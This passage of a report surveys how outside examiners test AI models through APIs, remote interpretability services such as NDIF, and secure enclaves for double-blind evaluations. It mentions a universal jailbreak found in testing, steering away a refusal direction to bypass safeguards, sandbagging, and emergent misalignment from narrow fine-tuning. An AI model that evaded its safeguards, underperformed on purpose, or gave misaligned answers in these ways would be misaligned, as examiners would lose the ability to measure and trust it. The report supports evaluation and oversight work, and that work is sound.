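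Other groups have extended the result. Researchers at Imperial College London obtained misaligned answers 40% of the time from models trained on bad medical or financial advice, and *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports lower alignment scores in two GPT and two Qwen models after training on insecure code. The exchange between Truthful AI and OpenAI is still the most instructive part of this research. Outsiders noticed something nobody was looking for, insiders used deeper access to find part of the mechanism, and outsiders then showed that an apparent fix could leave the problem in place.

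### Refusals, budgets and bans

Emergent misalignment was visible in answers to harmless questions. Dangerous abilities are harder to study through an API because the host's safeguards can block the answers that would reveal them. Anthropic sells its strongest model in two forms with the same capabilities. Claude Fable 5.2 is open to ordinary customers, while Claude Mythos 5.2 is only for organisations that Anthropic has verified, for instance for cybersecurity work. Since September 2026, Anthropic has charged for some requests that it refuses before the model writes anything, including those it classes as biology, so an ordinary customer testing for knowledge of pathogens may have to pay for many refused requests.

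Determined examiners can sometimes get past the safeguards. When AISI tested GPT-5.5, it found a universal jailbreak, a single method of attack that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. The earlier refusals therefore did not show the limit of the model's ability. OpenAI advises evaluators to report how many samples were spoiled by refusals, and regards avoidable underperformance as a measurement failure.

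But an ordinary account holder who tries the same thing may lose the account. Both companies hold subsidised researchers to the same usage policy as everyone else. Anthropic takes action when the share of an organisation's prompts that break the policy passes a threshold, and safety testing can easily exceed it. Anthropic can exempt researchers who already work closely with one of its employees, and it directs people who study jailbreaks to a bug bounty. OpenAI tells researchers who think it has suspended them by mistake to appeal. Neither programme accepts applicants from countries where the company does not offer its API. Even if bans are rare, a research group that depends on one account has a reason to avoid the questions most likely to get it banned.

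Budgets and rate limits (caps on how much a customer may send in a given time) restrict how many answers examiners can sample. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million output tokens, so a $1,000 grant buys 25 million. If each answer takes 2,000 tokens, including the reasoning, that is 12,500 answers. Detecting a one-in-a-thousand behaviour takes 3,000 samples per question, so the grant covers four questions.

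Tests in which a model works on its own for hours cost far more. In AISI's simulated computer networks, raising the token budget for an attack from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million. At Fable 5.2's input price of $8 per million tokens, 100 million tokens would cost $800 before any discount for repeated text. An academic with a standard grant could pay for one such attempt, and would probably have to report a result well below the best the model can do.

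### Which model is answering?

An examiner who sends a question to an API cannot see which model produced the reply. The host might answer some requests with a cheaper model, run the right model in a compressed form, or add its own instructions. Results drawn from a mixture of models may not accurately describe any of them.

An examiner who has a trustworthy copy of the model that the host claims to run can use statistical tests to check whether the API serves that model. One approach measures how much a set of answers from the API differs from a set from the copy. It works poorly when the host substitutes another model only occasionally. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), the test flagged a host that swapped a fifth of its answers about as often as it would flag an honest host. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a more sensitive method.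 For each prompt, the examiner takes one answer from the API and many from the copy, scores them all, and notes where the API's answer ranks. If both sources run the same model, every rank should come up equally often across prompts.

Honest hosts complicate these tests because they run the same model in different ways. They choose different temperatures, penalise repetition or insert a default system prompt, often without saying so. A test that ignores these differences will wrongly flag honest hosts, but allowing for them may leave it unable to detect dishonest ones. *API-TAIL* (2026) calibrated versions of the two earlier tests on a range of honest settings and found that, with 200 requests, neither could detect a host that swapped 10% of its answers.

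Their own method starts from the observation that an honest setting shifts all the answers together, while a substitute model produces individual answers that stand out. The examiner runs each answer through the copy and records the surprisal of every token, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the copy gave it. Each answer then gets a score:

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

Here sₜ is the surprisal of token t, Hₜ is the average surprisal under the copy's predictions at that point, and σₜ² is the variance. An answer that the copy might well have produced scores near zero, while one from another model tends to score higher. The examiner next finds the temperature at which the batch's scores sum to roughly zero, which removes most of the effect of the host's settings, then counts the answers that still score above 3 and compares that count with the copy's own counts under 16 to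 19 honest settings.

The researchers tried this on 26 services that appeared honest, and none set off a false alarm in more than 6.9% of simulated audits. With 200 requests, which cost less than 16 cents in API charges, the method caught a 10% swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and request type. Closely related models were harder to tell apart. When the older Qwen3.6-27B stood in for Qwen3.8-27B in short answers, the detection rate was 33% or 42%, depending on who hosted the older model, and in one set-up with longer answers it was zero.

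All these methods need a copy of the claimed model, so they work only for open-weight models, not for closed ones, including those that developers consider too hazardous to release. An examiner of a closed model can repeat old prompts to see whether the answers have changed, which may reveal an update. But this cannot show that the model behind the API is the one the developer named, or that the public gets the same model as the examiner.

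### Why uninvited examiners matter

Despite these limits, a query API is the easiest form of access to offer and to use. Developers already run one for their customers, and an examiner needs only a computer and a payment card. Anthropic tells researchers that they can open an account without contacting the company first. *API-TAIL* collected 143,955 answers for its main study and spent $29.92. Even Anthropic's training scheme for new safety researchers relies mainly on open models and public APIs, and Anthropic reports that more than 80% of participants in earlier rounds produced papers.

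No committee has to approve a project that uses an API, so people can also pursue questions that nobody would have thought to fund. Betley called emergent misalignment "a totally accidental finding", and his team could hardly have described it in an application for special access. A selection panel can judge examiners' records and plans, but it can't select them for discoveries they don't yet expect to make.

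OpenAI is withdrawing the function that made this discovery possible. After 6 January 2027, a small group that wants to know what narrow training does to OpenAI's newest models will need a private arrangement with the company. Otherwise it will have to work with open-weight models and hope the closed ones behave the same way.

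## What does running an examiner's own code on a hosted model add?

OpenAI's staff could trace emergent misalignment to features inside GPT-4o because their code could read and change the model's activations. Running their own code on a hosted model would give outside examiners much of the same access without the weights.

The main public example is the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service led by Northeastern University that researchers can use for free. Examiners write experiments for it with NNsight, an open-source library from the same team. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded the university $9 million for the project, according to *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI*, an announcement from NCSA, the supercomputing centre that supplies the hardware.

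### From a few lines of code to a result

A language model processes text in a series of layers, often several dozen. For every token, each layer receives a long list of numbers called a hidden state, updates it and passes it on. Researchers who study a model's internals usually insert their own code between these steps. With a small model, they can do this on one machine. But a model with 530 billion parameters (individual weights) needs about a terabyte of GPU memory, so its host has to split it across many processors, and the researcher has to adapt the experiment to the software that coordinates them. NNsight lets researchers write the experiment separately from that engineering.

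*NNsight and NDIF* gives an example in which an examiner wants to know what three neurons do in Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta. The examiner first loads a skeleton of the model, which has the names and sizes of its parts but no weights. They then write the experiment in PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks, as though the whole model were on their own computer. The code gives the model the prompt "The truth is the", sets the three neurons to a high value and keeps the output. Before carrying out these instructions, NNsight records them as an intervention graph, which describes each operation and where in the model it applies.

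NNsight then sends the graph as a text file to NDIF, which already has the model in memory. NDIF runs the model and performs the examiner's operations at the specified points. It returns only the values the examiner marked with the command `.save()` and clears the others from memory once no later step needs them. In this example, the model completes the sentence with "lie" instead of "truth".

In mathematical terms, the model's computation is a graph C = (V, A, E), where V is the set of values, A is the set of operations and E is the set of arrows connecting them. The experiment is a second, smaller graph, C′ = (V′, A′, E′). Two kinds of arrow join them:

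- getters, from V to A′, carry the model's values into the experiment
- setters, from V′ to A, carry the experiment's values back into the model

An edit cannot depend on a value that it changes, because the combined graph would then contain a loop. Within a single run, an examiner can therefore use values from layer 5 to alter layer 20, but not the reverse.

### The Colosseum and the Louvre

Activation patching copies a hidden state from one prompt into another to see whether the answer changes. *NNsight and NDIF* gives an example in which Llama-3.1-8B processes two prompts together, "The Colosseum is located in the city of" and "The Louvre is located in the city of". At layer 5, the code replaces the hidden state at the last token of "Louvre" with the one at the last token of "Colosseum", and the later layers run as usual. This changes the model's completion of the second prompt from "Paris"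 to "Rome".

The second prompt still mentions the Louvre, so the new answer must come from the copied hidden state. At that layer, this single hidden state carried enough information about the Colosseum to decide the answer. A query API would show only that the model names the right city for each building. However, the result does not show where the model stores the fact. The hidden state may already contain "Rome", or it may only identify the building, with later layers supplying the city. Researchers repeat the test at different layers and with many pairs of prompts to distinguish between such explanations.

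An examiner could try the same approach on the model that gave a vague answer about a pathogen. They might find a wording that gets a good answer, copy hidden states from that run into the run that gave the vague answer, and look for the layer where this improves the answer.

### Methods that remote execution allows

According to *NNsight and NDIF*, the library can express any experiment that researchers could write with PyTorch's own tools for inserting code into a model. These are the main methods:

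- **Probing** reads information from the activations. NDIF can train the probe beside the model, so they need not leave the host.
- **Patching** replaces one internal value with another, as in the Louvre example.
- **Steering** adds a chosen pattern to the activations to push the model towards or away from a behaviour.
- **Gradients** measure how much a small change in each internal value would change the output. Researchers can use them to estimate the effects of many patches without running each one.
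- **Small-scale training** adds a few new parameters to the model and trains only those. In one demonstration, the code trains an addition to the last layer of Llama-3.1-70B to answer "Paris" to a blank prompt. The whole training loop travels as one request, and the finished addition comes back to the examiner.

With remote execution, examiners can decide which part of the model to train and what to reward, choices that a fine-tuning API leaves to the host.

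Steering could also help an examiner separate ignorance from refusal. *ORIGAMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) surveys 20 interpretability methods, one of which relies on an earlier finding that a single direction in a model's activations governs refusal. An examiner who can remove that direction may not need the host to supply a helpful-only model. A malicious user could do the same, so the developer of a hazardous model has reason to vet people before running their code.

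### How many users share one model

Anthropic built an earlier system of this kind, Garçon, which let its own staff run any code on a hosted model. Such code could interfere with other people's work, so every user needed a separate copy of the model, which is expensive. NDIF instead accepts intervention graphs, and many users can share one copy. It attaches an experiment's operations to the model, runs the model, and detaches them before the next user's turn, so no experiment permanently changes the model.

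Users still have to queue. In a test with up to 100 simulated users requesting activations from Llama-3.1-8B at the same time, the median wait grew roughly in proportion to the number of users, and waits became less predictable. The NDIF team planned to let several users' experiments run in one pass through the model.

The team also compared NDIF with running NNsight directly on a computing cluster. The table gives the average time in seconds to prepare each model and to run activation patching on a batch of 32 examples.

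| Model | Preparation, cluster | Preparation, NDIF | Patching, cluster | Patching, NDIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 125 million parameters | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| OPT, 66 billion | 23.70 | 0.42 | 1.89 | 2.74 |
| Llama-3.1, 70 billion | 43.62 | 0.70 | 1.99 | 2.37 |

Patching takes longer on NDIF in all three cases because the request and results have to cross a network. NDIF saves time only because the model is already loaded. A researcher with a suitable cluster could load Llama-3.1-70B once and, after about 114 batches, make up the 43 seconds lost at the start. NDIF therefore saves such a researcher little time and is far more useful to people without a cluster.

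NDIF had a clearer advantage over Petals, a system in which volunteers' computers each run part of a large model. The two generated ordinary text at about the same speed, but NDIF was much faster at patching because it changes hidden states on its own machines and can return just the final measurement. A Petals user has to download the hidden states, edit them and send them back.

### Researchers still study small models

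The NDIF team built the service partly because interpretability research had fallen behind the models it was meant to explain. From 411 works cited in a 2024 review of the field, the team selected the 184 that ran experiments on the internals of open-weight models, and recorded the largest model in each. It compared these models by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing earns about 25%. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied no model that scored above 40%, although much better open-weight models were available. In 2019–2020, the median newly released open-weight model was 2.7 times as large as the median model studied, and by 2024 it was 10.3 times as large.

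*NDIF*, a later conference poster from Northeastern, also reports a survey of 184 studies, apparently the same one. The poster reports a 40% gap in MMLU performance between commonly studied models and the strongest ones.

These figures cover the papers that one review selected, and the team had to estimate scores for some older models. A small model may be the right choice for testing a new method. But an examiner who wants to know how a hazardous ability works has to study a model that has that ability, and a model that barely beats guessing on MMLU is unlikely to have it.

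Lack of computing power is only part of the explanation. A European trial of the same technology gave researchers free use of a 70-billion-parameter model, but they mostly chose smaller ones.

### The European trial

NSF pays for NDIF's computers, so users need a US affiliation or a US collaborator, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. Anyone can install the software for free, and in 2025 a group at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany used it to set up a European counterpart. *eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that ran from 12 May to 25 June. The organisers chose 16 of the 29 applicants, from seven countries, based partly on their expertise and partly on whether the server could handle their experiments.

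The server had eight GPUs with 48 gigabytes of memory each. The organisers mainly offered GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, and two versions of DeepSeek-R1, with about 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. These needed one, two and five GPUs respectively, which filled the server. Two models could not share a GPU, so GPT-2 small occupied a whole one while using very little of its memory. The participants mostly used GPT-2 and the 8-billion-parameter model, and only occasionally the largest. Their favourite methods included patching and the logit lens, which shows what the model would output if it stopped at an earlier layer.

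Use grew from a few scattered requests in mid-May to more than 700 on one day in late June. Participants complained most about slow downloads and interruptions. Fetching activations could take up to 30 minutes, models sometimes froze, and some crashed when they were split across several GPUs. Users asked for automatic recovery from lost connections, newer models, compressed results and a way to chain several steps of analysis into one job on the server.

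Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026) calculate in *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* that recording three kinds of activation in every layer of a 70-billion-parameter model while it writes 1,500 tokens produces about 5.9 gigabytes of data. This helps explain the slow downloads. An examiner who knows in advance that they need only a probe's score could compute it on the server and download a few bytes. People exploring an unfamiliar model often don't know what they want to measure, so they tend to save everything and look through it later. A host that limited downloads to protect a closed model would make that kind of exploration harder.

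Participants rated onboarding and ease of use at 4.2 out of 5, and everyone who responded wanted to keep using the service. About half thought it had saved them 10–30% of their time, a third estimated 30–50%, and one person estimated more. These proportions are consistent with only six respondents, and Heithoff and colleagues acknowledge that few participants gave feedback. The trial therefore shows that a small university can run such a service for a few weeks, but it provides little evidence of how satisfied a typical user would be.

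The organisers had more trouble when they tried to move the system to a supercomputer at another German university. The supercomputer runs jobs for fixed periods, but the system has to stay on to receive requests. The supercomputer also did not support NDIF's software packaging, so they had to rebuild parts of the system. Countries that want their own version may therefore need dedicated machines as well as time on existing ones.

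### Access built into fast serving systems

vLLM, a common program for serving models to the public, saves time by recording the sequence of GPU operations in advance and replaying it for each new token. Research tools usually insert their code in a way that breaks this recording, which slows the model down. In tests by Blum and colleagues, steering a single layer of Llama-3.1-8B increased the average delay between tokens by 154% with NNsight and 443% with TransformerLens, both popular research tools.

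The paper's own system, OrigaMI, compiles the inspection code into the recorded sequence, and the same steering added only 1.2% overhead. Across nine methods and up to four models, OrigaMI reduced tokens processed per second by an average of 1.84%. An operator can switch a method on or off while the model continues to serve other requests, and a switched-off method adds no measurable overhead.

Some methods still add substantial overhead. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into many features that researchers can try to interpret. Running one on a single layer increased the delay between tokens by 2.6–9.1%, and running them on five layers increased it by 13.5–42.8%. The autoencoders also take up memory that the server could otherwise use to handle more requests.

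Desai and colleagues sped up a different research method by recording the activations in every layer while the model generated its answer. The older tool they compared against ran the model again for each layer. For a 500-token answer from Llama-3.1-8B, this cut the time from 833 seconds to 20. The speeds they report for larger models are less certain, because the caption of one table still contains a note to replace dummy values with measured results.

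NDIF has also worked on speed. In December 2025 it released a reworked version of NNsight's vLLM support (NDIF release notes), so researchers who use it may see a smaller slowdown than Blum and colleagues measured.

With overheads this low, a developer could let examiners inspect the same running model that its customers use, instead of maintaining a slower copy for research. But OrigaMI is not ready to run outsiders' code, because it does not strictly separate the memory of different inspection programs or check whether a user's custom code is safe to include in the recorded sequence. A developer can accept those risks when its own staff write the code, but would have to remove them before letting outsiders run theirs.

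### Only open-weight models so far

All these public services and experiments use models whose weights anyone can download. In 2026, NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* featured Llama-3.1-405B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, GPT-J and an image generator. NDIF spares researchers the cost and engineering of running such models, but anyone with enough hardware could run the same experiments without NDIF.

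NDIF reports that it has reached more than 100 universities and laboratories and has more than 1,000 research citations. These figures suggest wide interest, but they don't show how many people use NDIF or how many experiments they run. The citations may also include work by researchers who ran NNsight on their own machines. NDIF also offers Workbench, a website where people can run experiments without writing code.

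A 2024 memo by Bau, who leads the project, already presented the NSF-funded service as a pilot for commercial and regulatory versions, in which hosts would give examiners access to closed models. He wanted some of the hosts to be neutral because companies that adapt a large model do not want to show their data and methods to its developer, who may be a competitor. The NSF service would be the first neutral host. To keep closed weights from leaking, Bau proposed contracts and limits on how much data could leave the host, and argued that NNsight users could do their work with very small downloads. The slow downloads in the European trial suggest that many users would first have to change how they work.

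No developer appears to have offered a closed model in this way since then. *NNsight and NDIF* lists lack of access to models such as GPT-4 and Claude as a key limitation and urges companies to adopt the system. NDIF still describes ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as offering only black-box access.

The NDIF pilot has tested the convenience of remote execution much more thoroughly than its secrecy. NDIF gives users a copy of the parameters to work with, which protects the shared model from alteration. If a user saves some of those parameters, it matters little when the weights are open, but the host of a closed model would have to prevent it. NNsight also loads a skeleton of the model onto the examiner's computer, which reveals the number and size of the model's layers. Developers of closed models often keep these details secret, so they would have to disclose them or hide them behind a modified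 interface.

Developers run this kind of code on their own closed models. Blum and colleagues note that Google uses probes to detect misuse in the public version of Gemini, and that Anthropic has tested similar probes on real customer traffic. In both cases, the company decided what to look for.

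## What does a secure enclave add, and how does a test inside one run?

A developer that runs an examiner's code on its own machines can read the code and every question and answer that passes through it, and the examiner has to trust the developer about which software is running. A secure enclave prevents the machine's operator from reading what is inside and lets outsiders check which software it runs. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) calls these two guarantees privacy and veracity.

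Engineers designed enclaves for customers who rent computers from a cloud company and don't want to trust it with their data. An AI test needs more protection than this, because the developer and the examiner share one machine and each has something to keep secret from the other.

### Keeping the operator out

Most computers can encrypt files on a disk and messages in transit, but they hold data unencrypted in memory while they work on it, so anyone who controls the machine can copy it. An enclave's hardware encrypts data before storing it in memory and decrypts it only when a computation needs it. According to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, this protects the data even if an attacker has taken over the operating system.

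The processor encrypts an enclave's memory with a new key each time the enclave starts, and destroys the key when the enclave stops. No software, including the cloud company's, can read the key, so someone who removed the memory chips would find only scrambled data. Large models run mainly on GPUs, which need similar protection. Nvidia's H100 was the first GPU to offer it.

Trask and colleagues do not claim that this makes trust unnecessary. They say the cloud company and the chip's manufacturer would have to collude to break the guarantees. The secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each chip must also never leak. Researchers have found several ways to attack enclave hardware.

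### Checking the software

Encrypted memory offers little protection if the software inside the enclave sends the memory's contents elsewhere. An administrator who could log in remotely might also show an examiner the right software and then replace it. Enclaves therefore run modified systems with no screen, keyboard or remote login, and with tight limits on outgoing messages. The examiner needs a way to confirm that the enclave is running such a system.

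The process begins with **measurement**. As the enclave starts, each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before handing over control. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different hash. The chain of hashes covers everything from the firmware to the program that runs the test.

For **attestation**, the chip puts these hashes in a report and signs it with its private key. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone confirm that the signature came from a genuine chip. The examiner sends a random number that the report must contain, which rules out an old report. The report also includes a public key that the enclave created when it started. The examiner encrypts the questions with that key, so only the enclave they have just checked can read them.

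A hash shows which file is running, but not what the file does. Computers usually run a compiled version of a program, which is very hard to read. **Reproducible builds** let an examiner link that version to the readable source code, because everyone who compiles the same source gets an identical file with the same hash. The examiner can read the source, compile it and compare the hash with the one in the attestation report, or ask someone they trust to do so. One honest person who repeats the build can expose a false published hash.

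Outsiders cannot rebuild the lowest layers, such as the processor's microcode, because the manufacturer keeps the source code secret. Trask and colleagues accept this limit partly because these layers are the same for every customer, so a cloud company could not use them to target one examiner.

### Why examiners want secrecy too

When an examiner tests a closed model through its API, the developer receives the questions in readable form. Even if the developer does not deliberately train on them, stored copies might accidentally end up in the next set of training data. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares a model that has seen the questions to a student who has seen the exam paper in advance.

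Trask and colleagues cite a study of 31 models that, by their reading, found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half. Another found that leaked questions raise scores more when there are more of them and when the model is larger. Trask and colleagues also mention a developer that tested 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published the best result. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) identifies the developer as Meta. An enclave alone would not prevent this selective reporting, because a developer could also enter 27 versions in a sealed test. The examiner would have to limit the number of attempts or report them all.

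Test designers keep some questions private. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones in each language, according to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*. But once an examiner sends a private prompt to a developer's API, it stays private only if the developer protects it. Isaac and colleagues, who work at Google, say that contracts and promises not to log prompts have long kept test prompts confidential. An examiner has no direct way to check that the prompts stayed confidential.

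The examiner could avoid the problem by running the model on their own machines, which is easy with an open-weight model. For closed models, Trask and colleagues know of no case in which an outside examiner received a leading model's unencrypted weights to protect a benchmark.

### A double-blind test, step by step

Suppose an examiner has 200 expert questions about a pathogen and wants to put them to a closed model without showing them to its developer. OpenMined, a nonprofit, makes open-source software called PySyft that can organise such a test. It would run roughly as follows:

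1. The developer provides a mock model, which accepts the same kinds of input as the real one but contains nothing secret. The examiner uses it to write and debug the test code, and can provide mock questions in return.
2. One party launches the enclave and pays for it. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
3. Both parties request an attestation report and check that the enclave is running the software they expect.
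4. Each party submits its code, and the other reviews it. The enclave will run the code only after both have approved it.
5. The weights and the questions travel into the enclave over encrypted connections.
6. The enclave runs the test and sends the result to whoever the parties chose beforehand. It then shuts down.

The approval in step 4 extends the enclave's protection from one user to two. Trask and colleagues explain this with a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. They could agree on a short program that takes both bank balances, outputs which is larger, and then deletes both. Each would read the program, check that the enclave was running it, and only then enter their balance.

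An AI test is harder to arrange because the programs may also be secret. The developer's code for running the model can contain valuable engineering, and the scoring code can reveal what the examiner is looking for. Neither party wants to approve code it cannot read.

Trask and colleagues' solution relies on secret code being made up of simple operations that are not themselves secret, such as adding two lists of numbers. A party can black out the sensitive parts of its code, and a tool called syft-restrict checks that the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list, which excludes anything that could send data out of the enclave. The examiner still does not know exactly what the hidden code does, but has good reason to believe that it cannot leak the questions.

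This is better at keeping the questions secret than at ensuring that the answers are genuine. Hidden code built entirely from approved operations could still make the tested model more cautious than the version customers use. The review also suits a fixed list of questions better than exploratory work, in which the examiner keeps changing the code.

### The 2024 rehearsal

In 2024, OpenMined ran the first pilot of this procedure with staff from Anthropic and AISI (then called the AI Safety Institute), using only public material. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the pilot as the first practical test of H100 enclaves for an AI evaluation involving two organisations. GPT-2, an old open-weight model, stood in for Anthropic's private models, and five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, for AISI's confidential questions.

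Anthropic and AISI each set up a server holding its real asset and a mock version. A researcher wrote the test code using the mock versions and submitted it with rules about how the enclave could use the assets and who would receive the output. Both organisations reviewed and approved the submission. The enclave, on Microsoft's Azure cloud, then received GPT-2 and the five rows, ran the test, returned the result to the researcher and shut down.

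With everyone on one call, it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds to write, approve and run a computation that applied a tiny public model to five rows of public data. Writing and approving it took almost 27 minutes, while moving the files, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds. The organisers had also planned to judge the pilot by how long each organisation took to get internal approvals, but their assessment gives no figure for this.

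Participants found the process too technical. They wanted something like the lock icon in a web browser, which shows that a connection is secure without displaying the certificates behind it. The pilot also left the model's architecture fully visible to the researcher. This did no harm with GPT-2, but the developer of a closed model would probably object.

### The 2026 test of Gemini

Two years later, Google DeepMind and its partners used the same approach to protect real secrets. On 27 August 2026, they announced double-blind tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a closed model that Google had made generally available in July 2025 as the fastest and cheapest of its family. They called these the first double-blind evaluations of a proprietary model of this class.

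The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) ran the first test. AVERI is a nonprofit that launched in January 2026 under Miles Brundage, the first author of *Frontier AI Auditing*. Its test used prompts from AILuminate's reserve set, which no model had ever processed. The prompts covered chemical, biological, nuclear and explosive hazards, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The Singapore AI Safety Institute then tested the same model with its own private prompts, written to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

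The enclave ran in Google's cloud on a single H100 GPU and an Intel processor that encrypts its memory. Google streamed the weights into it. AVERI encrypted its prompts before they entered, and only AVERI could decrypt the model's answers, which its staff then graded. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* confirms that Google could not see the prompts or responses in either test, and that neither examiner could see the weights.

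The participants explained how the tests worked but published no scores, so the public did not learn how safe the model was. AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures, according to MINT Research. MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* prohibit anyone from publishing unofficial results from any part of the benchmark, which may help explain the lack of published scores. But the participants do not give this rule as their reason, and it would not cover Singapore's own prompts.

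AVERI took no payment for the work. Its policy is to refuse cash from leading AI companies, but it accepts API credits from several, including Google DeepMind. Most of what is known about the pilot comes from the organisations that took part. The technical report's lead author, Andrew Trask, is affiliated with both OpenMined and Google.

### How far AVERI still had to trust Google

The pilot fell short of its design, according to the technical report. All of Gemini's code was supposed to be either readable or built from approved open-source operations, but rewriting the model's software to achieve this proved too much work. Some proprietary code remained that AVERI could neither inspect nor check against the approved list. Google told AVERI about this, and AVERI accepted it. AVERI had to trust Google not to include anything in that code that could pass on the prompts.

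Outsiders also could not fully check the enclave's operating system. Google publishes the source code and the expected hashes, and others have validated the build process. But each build includes a private signing key, so nobody outside Google can reproduce a build exactly to confirm that its hash matches the source. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report.

Each of these compromises might be minor if the cloud company had no interest in the test, but in this pilot Google was the developer, the cloud company and the verifier of the attestation. An examiner who feared that Google might read the prompts had to rely on Google for part of the evidence that it could not read them. The guarantee is therefore weaker than the general design suggests. The enclave still makes an accidental leak much less likely than an ordinary API does, and a deliberate leak would take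 more effort and involve more people.

Another company could host the enclave, as Microsoft did in 2024. The developer would then have to send its weights to machines owned by someone else, possibly a competitor. Neither pilot tested whether a developer would do this, because GPT-2's weights were already public and Gemini's stayed in Google's cloud.

The enclave adds less than 5% computing overhead, according to the report, though that figure comes from Nvidia and not from the pilot. The report also says that the main bottleneck is legal agreements and code review, as in 2024. Faster chips would do little to speed up either. Standard contracts and software that several developers have already approved might help more, since a small group of examiners cannot negotiate each test from scratch.

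The use of a single GPU is another limit. Trask and colleagues want to extend the method to groups of connected machines, because leading models are growing beyond trillions of parameters. The 2024 team warned that the timing of messages between GPUs in larger groups might reveal information about a model.

### Proving that customers get the tested model

Even a perfectly private test doesn't show whether the developer gives its customers the model that was tested. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to link the tested model to the one customers use. The method is also meant to let anyone verify the test results, whereas the Gemini pilot ended in a confidential report.

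Their scheme has three steps:

1. If the model is too large for the enclave, the developer loads it into one that makes a compressed version. The enclave signs a statement that links the hashes of the two versions.
2. The auditor and the developer load the test and the model into a fresh enclave. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement linking the hash of the model, the hash of the test and the score. This statement goes into a public log.
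3. When a customer later uses the model, it runs in another enclave, which first checks that the model's hash matches the log. Each answer comes with a signed statement that it was produced by the model that received that score.

The public log contains hashes, so it doesn't reveal the weights or the questions. A customer who receives a dangerous answer could give the signed statement to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something. Unlike statistical tests of APIs, the scheme would also work for a closed model of which the examiner has no trustworthy copy. However, it can show only that a model received a particular score on a particular test, and the signature would be equally valid if the test were poor.

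The developer would also have to serve its customers from enclaves. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* sets out design principles for such a service.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype that ran Llama-3.1-8B in Amazon's enclaves, which had no GPU. They had to compress the model to four bits per weight to fit it into memory. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, on general knowledge, summarising and toxic content. The compressed model scored 51.4% on general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on a GPU.

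The enclave produced 1.84 tokens per second at a cost of $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. The same number of processor cores without an enclave produced 2.04 tokens per second at $2.61 per 100,000. The enclave cost more mainly because it needed a larger machine. A GPU without an enclave produced 202 tokens per second at $0.12 per 100,000, so the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's introduction puts this ratio at 21.7, but by the paper's own figures that is the ratio for the processor without an enclave. Most of the gap between the enclave and the GPU comes from the enclave's lack of a GPU, so the prototype is a poor guide to what an audit would cost on newer hardware.

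The scheme depends on trusting the hardware's maker, in this case Amazon. An auditor could repeat the test on several makers' enclaves and let readers decide which signature to believe. But the developer would then have to load the weights, and the auditor the questions, into every enclave, and a flaw in any one could expose either.

### Looking inside a model in an enclave

Examiners could not see the model's internals in either pilot, so they could not have distinguished ignorance from sandbagging. The hardware doesn't rule out deeper access, though, because an enclave can run any code that both parties approve.

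Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has designed a system for this. An earlier policy brief from the group, which OpenMined's *Model Access for Evaluations* summarises, called for evaluations under the EU's code of practice to combine black-box testing with de facto white-box access and with information from outside the model. Its newer design comes from work by Alejandro Tlaie, one of the two authors of the paper on evaluations that go deeper than black-box testing. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, describe what an examiner could do with it:

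- record the model's activations
- steer the model
- compute gradients for each part of the input
- see which parts of the network the model uses for each token, if it is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts at a time

Controls restrict and monitor all output from the enclave. They are needed because the enclave's encryption stops the operator from reading the memory but does not limit what approved code sends out. Code that exported every activation would reveal far more about a model than a list of answers does.

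*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, an abstract from the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes a similar plan, with a standard interface that would give examiners useful signals without the raw parameters and three ways of dividing control between the parties. According to the abstract, the enclave hardware is ready for use, but the inspection layer still needs to be built and tested.

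Pour Demain has since tested part of its design on GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters. The model ran in an enclave with eight Nvidia H200 GPUs, and vllm-lens, an open-source tool from AISI, recorded its activations. The published figures come from Tinfoil, which provided the enclave and sells such services. On Tinfoil's website, McCann-Sayles and Verma report that enclave protection added 33–38% to the running time, compared with 5–7% for ordinary use of a model.

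The difference comes from how the processor and the GPU communicate. In an enclave, the GPU computes at nearly full speed, but the hardware has to encrypt everything that passes between the GPU and the processor. In ordinary use this happens rarely, because vLLM replays a recorded sequence of GPU operations with a single instruction per token. Like other research tools, vllm-lens can't work with the recording and turns it off, so the processor has to send hundreds of separate instructions for every token, each of which must be encrypted.

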